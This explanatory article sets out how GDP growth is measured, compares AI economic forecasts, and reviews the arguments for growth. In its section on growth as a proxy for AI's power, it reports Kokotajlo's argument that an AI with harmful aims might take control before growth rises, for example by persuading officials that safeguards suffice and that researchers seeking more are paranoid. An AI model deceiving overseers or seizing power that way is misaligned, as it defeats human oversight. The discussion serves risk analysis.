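# Economic growth as a goal in AI forecasts: what GDP measures and what it misses

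## What is GDP growth, and how is it calculated?

Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's size, is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP growth is the percentage by which GDP rises from one year to the next, usually after adjusting for price changes. Most forecasters who put a number on the economic effect of artificial intelligence (AI) state it as GDP growth, so understanding their forecasts requires knowing what GDP includes and how yearly growth rates compound.

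### Adding up output without counting it twice

A final good is one that its buyer consumes or keeps as an investment. Intermediate inputs are goods and services that firms buy and use up in making their own products, such as a bakery's flour. The price of a loaf already includes the cost of the flour, so adding flour sales to bread sales would count the flour twice. Statisticians avoid this by counting only each firm's value added, which is its sales minus the cost of its intermediate inputs.

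In a hypothetical economy of three firms, a mill grows its own wheat and sells $30 of flour to a bakery. A software company charges the bakery $10 for a year's use of a program that predicts how many loaves to bake. The bakery sells $100 of bread to households.

| Firm | Sales | Intermediate inputs | Value added | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | $30 | $0 | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| Software company | $10 | $0 | $10 | $7 | $3 |
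| Bakery | $100 | $40 | $60 | $45 | $15 |
| Total | $140 | $40 | $100 | $72 | $28 |

Sales total $140, but GDP is $100, the sum of value added. Households also spend $100 on bread, and workers and owners earn $100 ($72 plus $28). These totals match because every dollar the bakery takes in becomes income, either for its own workers and owners or, through its suppliers, for theirs. If the software company doubled its fee and the bakery paid the increase out of profit, GDP would still be $100, but $10 of value added would move from the bakery to the software company.

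The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025), the agency that calculates US GDP, calls these the production, income and expenditures approaches. The best known is the expenditures approach, which textbooks write as C + I + G + X − M. It adds consumer spending, business investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracts imports because the retail and inventory data behind the other items do not separate foreign goods from domestic ones. When a household pays $1,000 for a laptop that a shop imported for $800, consumption rises by $1,000 and imports by $800, so GDP rises by the $200 that domestic firms added. The three totals differ a little because each uses different data. Only the expenditures total is ready for the first US estimate, about 30 days after a quarter ends.

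GDP includes some output that has no market price. According to *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021), the Bureau of Economic Analysis values policing and public schooling at what they cost to provide, and counts the rent that owner-occupied homes would fetch. GDP excludes capital gains because a rise in the price of an existing asset is not production, so a jump in an AI company's share price adds nothing to GDP. GDP is "gross" because statisticians don't subtract the wear and ageing of buildings and machines.

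"Domestic" refers to where production happens. All the value added by a Japanese-owned car plant in the United States counts toward US GDP, including the profit that goes to Japan. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDP, and in much of the literature on AI, "explosive growth" means gross world product growing by more than 30% a year. Total GDP can rise just because the population grows, so comparisons of living standards use GDP per person. If GDP grows by 3% while the population grows by 1%, GDP per person grows by about 2%.

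### Separating quantities from prices

Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices, so it rises with inflation even if the country produces nothing extra. Statisticians calculate real GDP by removing price changes, mostly by dividing spending by a price index, or deflator. If spending on a product is $14 and its price index has risen from 100 to 112, real output is $14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50 at the old prices.

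Separating growth in quantity from changes in price is simple for one product, but with two the answer depends on which year's prices one uses. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating Methods* (2023) gives an example. In the first year people buy 10 apples at $0.20 and 30 oranges at $0.10, for a total of $5. In the second year they buy 20 apples at $0.25 and 20 oranges at $0.20, for a total of $9. Nominal spending rises by 80%, but the quantity of fruit grows by 20% when valued at first-year prices and by only 5.9% at second-year prices. The results differ because the price of oranges doubled while the price of apples rose by a quarter, so second-year prices give more weight to oranges, which people bought less of. Neither set of prices is more correct, so the agency takes the geometric mean of the two results, √(1.200 × 1.059) = 1.127, and records real growth of 12.7%.

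It repeats the calculation for every pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together into a chain, which is why economists call the method chain-weighting. A simpler formula comes very close to it, as Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, explains:

real growth ≈ (s₁ × g₁) + (s₂ × g₂) + …

Here s is a product's share of total spending, averaged over the two years, and g is the growth in its quantity. If bread accounts for 90% of spending and software for 10%, and the quantity of bread grows by 1% and that of software by 20%, real growth is (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 20%), or 2.9%. The changes in the fruit example are too large for ordinary percentages, but with logarithmic growth rates the formula gives (0.478 × 0.693) − (0.522 × 0.405), or about 0.120, which converts to 12.7%.

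The formula limits how much any one product can add to GDP growth. If software made up 1% of spending and its quantity doubled in a year, it would add one percentage point to growth, however remarkable the software was. A product that did not exist the year before has no earlier quantity from which to measure growth.

Until 1996 US statisticians instead valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Whelan, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, calculated that under this method US growth in 1998 would have been 4.5% at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. The figures differ mainly because computing power had become so much cheaper that the computers of 1998 would have been worth vastly more at 1970 prices. A fixed-price index could therefore have shown "explosive" growth in a year that Americans experienced as good but ordinary. Chain-weighting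 removes the dependence on a base year, but it is less convenient because the real figures for the parts of GDP no longer add up exactly to the real total.

### How growth rates compound

An economy that grows at an annual rate g for n years ends up (1 + g)ⁿ times its original size. At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a good estimate of the doubling time in years, so an economy growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. At 30% a year, it doubles in under three years.

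| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,620 times |

People tend to misjudge growth figures when they start from the rate. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that this implies. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year 15 takes about 6.1% a year for the remaining ten.

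US agencies publish quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much GDP would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's pace. For example, they report a 5% rise in one quarter as 21.6%. A single quarter at a high annual rate is therefore much weaker evidence of rapid growth than a full year at that rate.

A forecast of faster growth can also mean either a temporary or a permanent rise in the growth rate, and the two look alike at first. Suppose that AI lets a country produce 10% more than it otherwise would, and that firms take ten years to adopt it fully. If the economy would have grown by 2% a year without AI, it grows by about 3% a year during that decade and then goes back to 2%. It remains 10% larger than it would have been without AI, which economists call a level effect. If AI instead raises the growth rate from 2% to 3% permanently, the economy is again about 10% larger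 after ten years, but after fifty years it is 63% larger.

Ten years of GDP figures would look nearly the same whether the rise in growth was temporary or lasting, so telling the two apart depends on the forecaster's reasoning about why growth rises. Many forecasts of AI's economic effect describe a temporary rise, known as a level effect. The forecaster estimates how much cheaper AI will make certain tasks and spreads the saving over the years of adoption. The extra growth stops when adoption is complete, which a headline of "one extra point of growth a year" leaves out. For growth to stay higher, something has to keep improving, for example because AI speeds up the discovery of new technology year after year.

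### Where the measure came from

In the first years of the Great Depression the US government had no reliable figure for how far the economy had shrunk. Senator Robert La Follette wanted more federal spending and needed data on where it should go, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). In 1932 the Senate passed his resolution directing the Commerce Department to report on national income. The department put Simon Kuznets, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, in charge of the work and sent the report, *National Income, 1929-32*, to the Senate in January 1934.

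*National Income, 1929-1932* (Kuznets, 1934), a summary published that June, put the income the country produced at $83.0 billion in 1929 and $39.4 billion in 1932, a fall of 53%. Prices had also fallen, and Kuznets had no price index broad enough to correct for this properly. A rough comparison with wholesale prices suggested a real fall of 30% to 40%.

Kuznets acknowledged that the total left out unpaid work within families, illegal trades such as bootlegging, and the rental value of owner-occupied homes, which statisticians now include. The report also warned that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national ...", a passage that the former UN statistician Johnston (2024) quotes in *Beyond GDP*. In other passages, which Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reproduces, Kuznets gave examples of mistakenly inferring welfare from income, such as assuming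 that a 30% fall in real national income means an equal fall in welfare, or that a country with twice its neighbour's income is twice "as well off". Kuznets allowed that such statements could be true, but only with a long list of conditions.

War planners needed to know what a country would have to give up to build tanks and aircraft, which national income did not show. In 1942, US officials therefore introduced estimates of total spending by category, which grew into gross national product (GNP). GNP is similar to GDP but counts what a country's residents produce, wherever they produce it. GDP replaced GNP as the headline US figure in 1991. A 1947 report by the British economist Richard Stone for a League of Nations committee laid the foundation for common international rules, the System of National Accounts.

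Those rules still change. US statisticians began to count software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013. They had previously treated business spending on both as an intermediate input, so each change raised measured GDP without any increase in production. The latest international version of the rules, the sixth, is the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, which keeps the basic framework of the 2008 rules and adds guidance on globalisation and digitalisation. As Johnston notes, it also recommends a measure of household income that includes free public services such as health care and education, which comes closer than GDP to what households have to live on.

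## Why do AI forecasters measure AI's impact by GDP growth?

Forecasters measure AI's impact by GDP growth largely because the figures already exist. Statistical agencies publish them every quarter, the records go back decades, and one percentage covers every industry that AI might change. Anyone can compare a forecast of 10% growth with past growth and check it later. But a figure that suits one purpose can be wrong for another, and people use GDP growth in at least four ways: as a goal, as a quantity to predict, as an input to budgets, and as a proxy for how powerful or disruptive AI has become.

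### Four uses of a growth figure

People who treat growth as a goal read a higher forecast as better news. The economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), observes that nearly all economic studies of AI focus on how far it could raise productivity, while few address what the higher productivity will be for. High growth can also come with high unemployment. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth of 15% a year comes with unemployment of nearly one in five among cognitive workers.

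A clear definition matters more than importance when choosing a quantity to predict. Matthew Barnett, who thinks AI may greatly speed up growth, has a bet with the sceptic Ted Sanders that runs until 2043. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if either gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in a single year. The energy condition means he could win even if AI transformed physical production in ways that GDP failed to record.

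Budget offices need growth forecasts to project tax revenue and debt. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical forecast from US government agencies and private forecasters at 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Growth of 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% would make US GDP 25% larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion rather than $43.7 trillion. But revenue also depends on what kind of income grows. Tax systems generally tax wages while letting firms deduct what they spend on automation, so if AI shifted income from workers to the owners of machines, revenue could grow more slowly than GDP.

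Researchers who worry about AI's dangers often use growth as a proxy for AI's power because they assume very powerful AI would make the economy grow very fast. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, some respondents reason that extremely capable AI might instead lower real GDP by leading large numbers of people to leave the workforce.

### What the main forecasts predict

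Much of the AI literature takes its 30% threshold for explosive growth from Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. Davidson argued that for most of history, more output let the population grow, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again, so growth sped up. After about 1880, families had fewer children as they became richer, which broke this loop, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI that could replace people in both production and research might restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

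Similar figures have since become common in the AI industry. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks rates of 30% or more are possible within a decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for an economy that doubles, perhaps repeatedly, in the 2030s.

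Most economists give far lower numbers. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects both low and high forecasts. The lower ones come from sources including the economist Daron Acemoglu, the bank Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The higher ones include a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI. The table shows some of these forecasts alongside more recent figures.

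| Forecast | Quantity | Horizon | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | US TFP growth | 10 years | At most 0.07 points a year extra |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | Size of US GDP | By 2035 | 1.5% larger |
| IMF (2025) | Level of European productivity | 5 years | About 1% higher |
| OECD (2025) | Labour productivity growth in countries with high AI exposure | 10 years | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year extra |
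| Goldman Sachs (2023) | US labour productivity growth | 10 years after widespread adoption | Just under 1.5 points a year extra |
| Karger and colleagues, median economist | US GDP growth | To 2050 | 2.5% a year |
| The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | US GDP growth | By 2050 | 3.5% a year |
| Moll and Imas | GDP growth in advanced economies | Next 10 to 15 years | 4 to 5% a year as a baseline |
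| Amodei (2026) | GDP growth | Unspecified | 10 to 15% a year |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Output growth | Full automation within 20 years | About 18% a year |
| Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) | Gross world product growth | By 2035 | 30% a year |

These numbers are less comparable than they look. Goldman Sachs and the Penn Wharton Budget Model both give about 1.5, but Goldman's figure is extra growth every year, which would raise output per hour by about 16% after ten years. Penn Wharton's is the total gain by 2035, about a tenth as large. Some forecasts count only the growth AI would add, while others include growth that would have happened anyway. The two highest rows come from models that assume AI will automate most or all work. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said that 30% average growth over ten years is not a personal prediction for the United States.

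### Experts disagree more about economics than about AI

The widest survey of expert opinion so far, by Karger and colleagues, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 academic economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or study AI at policy institutes, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and 401 members of the public.

Respondents first forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, taking into account their own views on AI. They then read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, gave the probability that each would be the most accurate, and forecast the economy again under each one. In the rapid case AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and research that once took years takes months or days. A capability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability.

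The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, a little above official forecasts. They expected AI to keep advancing, and the average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, including 14% for rapid. Even in the rapid case, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050. The United States last sustained faster growth for a decade in 1992–2001. The economists were much less sure of this figure, and their 80% intervals ran from 1% to 7%, still short of Amodei's range. They explained that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and chip factories take years to build. They also expected an ageing population to hold growth back.

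Because each respondent gave separate forecasts for each scenario, the researchers could separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about its economic effects. For example, two economists might both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one might expect it to bring 2% growth and the other 7%. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run outcomes was mostly about economic effects, contrary to Cunningham's view that people differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) similarly traces the persistent gap between the two camps to their starting beliefs.

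The result may overstate the role of economics. The scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030, but the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two forecasters who assume the same AI in 2030 may expect very different AI by 2050, and that difference would appear in the results as a disagreement about economic effects.

### Why Moll and Imas doubt double-digit growth

Moll and Imas don't think economic theory rules out double-digit growth. In a standard growth model, adding machines while the number of workers stays fixed brings smaller and smaller gains, because each new machine has fewer people to run it. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, this limit weakens or disappears. Machines can then produce more machines, and growth can explode even with parameter values that look innocuous.

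In practice, they argue, five assumptions must all hold:

1. AI automates work quickly, and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
3. Buyers exist for the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research and development, so that technology itself improves explosively.

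The second assumption matters because a product's effect on GDP growth depends on its share of spending, which could shrink as automation made the product cheaper. Spending would move towards whatever remained scarce, such as land, or services that people want from other people. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by the growth economist Charles Jones of how much such bottlenecks could matter. In it, AI that replaced all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, might raise GDP by only 19%. Spread over twenty years, that is less than one extra percentage point of growth a year.

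A list of conditions like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%. But they are not independent, since AI good enough to automate the whole economy would probably be good at research too. The fifth condition may also be unnecessary. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) found that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise growth in standard models.

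Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in Epoch AI's model could exceed 20% with only 30% of tasks automated, though they consider the model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They conclude that people who are nearly certain that explosive growth will or won't happen are probably overconfident. Moll and Imas call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast. That baseline is still about double the current rate, and higher than the surveyed economists expected even with rapid AI progress.

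Moll has also bet on the question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. They have staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so they would break even on average if their chance of winning were 20%. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

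The bet tests a narrower claim than the essay makes. Growth of 12% a year would be strong evidence against Moll and Imas's view, but Moll would still win the bet. The bet also ends in 2033, years before the end of the period they discuss.

### Growth as a proxy for AI's power

People concerned with AI's risks often forecast growth to learn when AI will become powerful and how much warning society will get. Two influential definitions tied those questions to GDP. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecast AI progress, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, so Cotra's definition implies growth of about 30% a year, the same as Davidson's threshold.

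Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used growth to define the speed of "takeoff", the period when AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts, his definition counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would mean faster world growth than any on record. But it would give governments several years to notice the change and respond.

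Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), objected that the most important date might pass before growth accelerated at all. Kokotajlo called it the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI's capabilities would cause both faster growth and loss of control, each after some delay, but the capabilities responsible and the delays may differ between the two.

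GDP growth might not reflect AI's impact, partly because of cost. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay that for a brilliant strategist. Accelerating the world economy could also take years, because firms have to design new products, build factories and displace established competitors. Taking political or military power can be quicker, and Kokotajlo notes that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with harmful aims might need to do even less, such as persuading officials that current safeguards work and that the researchers asking for more are paranoid. Rival governments might keep their best systems to themselves, so these systems would add little to GDP. According to *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, regulation may also keep AI from transforming industries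 such as housing and medicine, which would leave very capable AI with little effect on growth.

According to Kokotajlo's later review of the post, Christiano was not persuaded. He replied that companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier technologies, so they could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. This reply works best for AI that companies sell widely. It is weaker if a developer keeps its strongest systems for its own research, or a government keeps them secret, because then few customers can use them.

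Another reply is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can take control of the world, so growth should accelerate somewhat before AI could take control. Kokotajlo answered that AI might have to automate something like 30% of human tasks to accelerate growth, and that by then it could probably do at least one of the things that lead to loss of control. The 30% figure is illustrative, and neither side had data on which abilities would come first.

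Kokotajlo also gave a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in gross world product picked up sharply only around 1850. A commenter on the forum version replied that growth was already exceptional by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year. A population growing at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000 would have become about 4,000 times larger, whereas common estimates of the world's actual increase are closer to 50 times. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported the argument less than it had seemed to. The wider argument doesn't depend on the example, and in the later review Kokotajlo still thought that loss of control would probably come before growth accelerated.

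GDP is at least concrete, and a poor proxy can be better than none. Kokotajlo suggested the market value of leading AI projects as a better proxy. Investors pay for profits they expect, so share prices could rise years before output does.

The economist Philip Trammell used to see a much tighter link between AI's effect on growth and its wider importance. Trammell's reasons for changing position would apply even if people kept control of AI and used it everywhere. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) accepts that richer countries are nearly always better places to live, and that GDP and prosperity have risen together over time. But these are comparisons between places and periods, whereas forecasters compare possible futures with different technologies. AI might produce vast quantities of existing goods in one future, while in another it might also create new goods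 that people value more but whose output grows slowly. People would then spend more on the slow-growing goods, which would lower measured growth even though everyone was better off.

Even if AI were certain to automate all work, GDP growth would remain very uncertain under Trammell's forecast. Trammell gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, permanently keeps growth below ten times today's rate. If that doesn't happen and AI automates everything, Trammell still sees a one in four chance that growth peaks below that level. The combined chance of growth staying below ten times today's rate is therefore 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3), or one half. Trammell also gives a one in four chance, given full automation, that growth peaks at more than a trillion times today's rate.

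Trammell therefore recommends choosing a measure to fit the question. Energy consumption would show how fast people and machines were using up physical resources. Interest rates and what people pay to reduce their risk of death would provide a better measure of welfare. GDP growth might still be a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, provided that people's spending roughly matches their attention.

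### Growth and AI's abilities in late 2026

By September 2026, AI's abilities had moved far ahead of its effect on economic growth. OpenAI had used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Moll and Imas cite this as evidence that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they put current growth at about 2%, so anyone who judged AI by GDP alone would have missed a major advance.

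GDP growth is an especially poor proxy for AI's progress in mathematics. A proof has few buyers, and national accounts value most research at roughly what it costs, however important the result. AI can also write a proof without a factory, a licence or a change in how other firms work. If AI becomes much better at mathematics without raising growth, that is therefore weaker evidence against the proxy than a similar gap in robotics would be. It still undermines the argument, which Kokotajlo criticised in 2020, that AI could not be close to transforming the world because it had not yet noticeably raised growth.

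Cotra's definition is still usable, because it concerns how fast the economy would grow if people used AI wherever that was profitable. Actual growth of 2% doesn't show whether the systems of 2026 qualify, since most firms had barely begun to use them. Forecasters therefore can't simply read the answer from GDP statistics, though being able to do so was much of the appeal of a definition based on growth. Christiano's definition can't be applied yet, since world output has not doubled in either four years or one.

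Economic growth over the next several generations of AI should help settle the dispute between Christiano and Kokotajlo. If Christiano is right about short product cycles, the systems of 2026 should noticeably raise growth before much stronger ones replace them. Kokotajlo's warning that GDP would react too late will look much more convincing if growth stays near 2% while several more generations arrive.

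## Why do economists and governments want growth?

Economists and governments mostly want growth for what it brings, such as longer lives, better public services and more manageable debt. The common arguments for growth rest on different premises, so one can fail without undermining the others.

### Small differences in growth compound

In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the economist Tyler Cowen calculates that if a country raised its growth rate by two percentage points, its income after 55.5 years would be three times what it would otherwise have been. He adds that if the United States had grown by one percentage point less each year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexico.

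The arithmetic is correct, but it supports growth as a goal only if two further premises hold. The first is that the extra growth lasts, so the argument doesn't apply if AI has only a level effect. The second is that higher income makes people better off, which needs empirical evidence.

### Richer countries meet more basic needs

Much of that evidence comes from comparing countries. In *The Case for Economic Growth as the Path to Better Human Wellbeing* (2024), the development economist Lant Pritchett argues that high GDP per person is necessary for high material well-being and, in practice, sufficient. He calls this "a fact, but not a theorem", because growth could in principle fail to help people.

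Pritchett and Lewis (2022), in *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough*, tested the link between GDP per person and basic living standards in 167 countries. They started with 22 measures of health, education, living conditions and the natural environment, and classed the 14 that correlated most closely with each other as "basics", including nutrition, shelter, schooling and life expectancy. They left GDP out of this selection to avoid choosing measures because they matched it. GDP per person accounted for 81% of the variation between countries in an index of these basics. Countries with about $2,000 a person or less scored at most 42 on the index, while those with $27,000 or more scored at least 74.

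Pritchett and Lewis tested whether the result depends on how the index is built by constructing 100,000 other indexes from randomly chosen measures and weights. Even in the index least related to GDP, GDP per person accounted for a third of the variation, although nearly three-quarters of that index's weight fell on child wasting and fine-particle pollution.

A correlation between countries doesn't prove that growth causes the improvement, since a competent government might produce both growth and good schools. The link also doesn't extend to everything people value. Mental health and all the environmental measures were not among the basics, and Pritchett (2021) found that growth made no difference to physical safety. Corvalan objects that GDP cannot show how poverty varies within a population. In Equatorial Guinea, an extreme case, a corrupt government kept the country's oil wealth for a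 few people, and basics remained poor despite high GDP per person.

The benefits also shrink as countries get richer. When GDP per person is about $6,450, a 1% increase goes with a 0.46% higher score on the basics index. At $27,000 the figure is 0.20%, and Pritchett and Lewis put it at about 0.10% for Denmark. Devpolicy's *Fewer adjectives, more focus on economic growth for development* (2022) concludes that more growth in the United States, Britain or Australia would probably do little for basic well-being. Many AI forecasts concern these countries, so basic well-being is only a weak reason to want the growth they describe, unless it spreads to poorer countries.

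### Growth helps pay for public services and debt

Rich countries have more immediate reasons to want growth. It produces the tax revenue that pays for older people's benefits, and it helps governments manage their debt. In the Joint Economic Committee's *Driving Production Through Human Capital and Innovation* (2026), David Schweikert, the US congressman who chairs the committee, argues that the United States needs strong growth to keep its promises to an ageing population.

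Economists usually measure the burden of debt by its ratio to GDP, which changes each year by approximately:

change in debt ratio ≈ (r − g) × d + deficit before interest

Here r is the interest rate on the debt, g is GDP growth and d is the current ratio. The deficit is also measured as a share of GDP. Suppose a government's debt equals one year's GDP and it pays 3% interest. If GDP grows by 2%, the government must raise about 1% of GDP more than it spends before interest to keep the ratio steady. If GDP grows by 4%, it can spend about 1% of GDP more than it raises, again before interest, and the ratio will still be steady.

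This reasoning assumes that the government can tax the new income and that interest rates don't rise along with growth. In standard models they do rise, because people who expect to be much richer want to borrow more and save less. Faster growth would still shrink old debt with a low fixed rate, but it would do less to make new borrowing affordable. Growth can also raise government spending, since governments have to compete with private employers for nurses and teachers. The Center for American Progress recommends that the United States aim for a small surplus before interest in good times, if it can do so without burdening the most vulnerable. With such a surplus, controlling the debt would depend less on fast growth.

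### Rising incomes may make people more tolerant

The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman makes a political argument for growth in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (2007). He observes that people judge their living standards against both how they used to live and how others live, and that satisfaction from one comparison can partly replace satisfaction from the other. People therefore care less about being ahead of others when their own lives are improving than when incomes stagnate. Friedman argues that this makes them less hostile to immigrants and minorities and more generous to the poor when living standards rise.

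Friedman finds this pattern in American attitudes to immigration. The anti-immigrant violence of the 1850s largely disappeared during the industrial expansion after the Civil War, but agitation returned with the long farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s. Congress passed restrictive laws in 1921 and 1924, after two downturns, and liberalised immigration in 1965, during a long boom.

There are also historical counterexamples, several of which Friedman lists. The Depression helped the Nazis rise from 2.6% of the vote in 1928, but in the United States it led to a more open and democratic society. Friedman suggests that hardship there was so widespread that Americans felt they were all in the same situation. If so, income alone doesn't determine how people react. Friedman also expected China to move towards democracy if incomes there kept growing by about 7% a year. China grew at close to that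 pace for more than another decade, but it remained a one-party state and abolished presidential term limits in 2018.

If Friedman is right, growth brings a lasting improvement in the political mood only if most people's incomes keep rising. The improvement from a large one-off gain would fade as people got used to it. Growth that went mainly to a few owners of AI companies would bring no improvement, however much it raised GDP.

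### Cowen's moral case for growth

Cowen goes further than the others and gives growth priority over most other social aims. In outline, the argument of Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* is:

1. Life in a much richer society is better for almost everyone.
2. Sustained growth eventually makes a society much richer.
3. Benefits do not matter much less because they come in the distant future.
4. Societies should therefore give priority to sustainable growth, as long as they respect absolute human rights.

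Most policies help some people and hurt others, and philosophers disagree about how to weigh the gains against the losses. The first premise is meant to avoid this problem. Cowen thinks large differences in wealth make the comparison easy, since nearly everyone would be better off in Denmark than in Burkina Faso.

Cowen wants to grow "Wealth Plus" rather than GDP. Schwarz (2019) quotes the book's definition, which adds leisure, household production and environmental amenities to the economic value that GDP measures. If a country raised its GDP by making everyone work far longer hours, its Wealth Plus could fall.

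A broader measure such as Wealth Plus is harder to agree on. The Cato Institute's review of *Stubborn Attachments* cites Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no voting rule meeting a few reasonable conditions can always turn individual preferences into a consistent social ranking. People who value leisure and clean rivers differently may therefore disagree about whether Wealth Plus has risen. Such disagreement matters less when everything improves at once than when a country has to give up some of one good to get more of another.

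Joshua Kim, a sociologist at Dartmouth College who replied to Cowen in Cato Unbound, accepts that growth compounds but asks why that should determine today's choices. If Kim's grandchildren will be much richer anyway, perhaps society could give up some growth for community colleges or a higher minimum wage. Cowen concedes that past a certain level of comfort, a utilitarian has only "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth. The case for growth is stronger for people who also value creativity and discovery for their own sake.

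Cowen worries most that progress might not last, in which case the enduring benefits would be an illusion. The emphasis on lasting growth can also be a reason not to build AI as fast as possible. A delay that made a permanent catastrophe less likely would postpone some benefits to protect all the later ones, which Cowen's third premise gives nearly full weight.

### What governments want from AI

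Governments draw on several of these arguments. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the technology secretary Peter Kyle wanted AI to drive economic growth, on which he said "the prosperity of our people" and the performance of public services depend. This combines the arguments from living standards and public finances. The plan also expressed hope that AI would help Britain achieve the highest sustained growth in the G7. In the foreword to the UK government's response, the prime minister Keir Starmer also mentioned benefits that don't depend on growth, such as better scheduling of hospital appointments and shorter waiting lists.

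The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also links productivity to living standards, but much of its case is about America's position relative to other countries. Its title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and it presents the Trump administration's policies as groundwork for American "AI dominance". This is a different reason to want growth, because countries cannot all move ahead of each other, even though they can all become richer. A government might also pursue a national lead even if its citizens gained little.

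India's government think tank, NITI Aayog, makes the argument from development. Its *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025) presents AI as a way to meet the national goal of becoming a developed country by 2047. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Adoption Can Bridge $1.4 Tn Growth Gap* (2025), the think tank expects GDP of $6.6 trillion in 2035 if growth continues at 5.7% a year, but thinks AI could help raise it to $8.3 trillion, which implies growth of about 8% a year. Pritchett and Lewis's results support India's aim better than they support Britain's or America's, because India's GDP per person was about $6,400 in 2018, close to the level at which growth does most to meet basic needs.

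The American documents don't make a case for explosive growth. The Council of Economic Advisers and the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both cite a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that AI able to do every human task would make growth explosive, but both largely leave such AI out of their analysis.

### How closely does welfare follow GDP?

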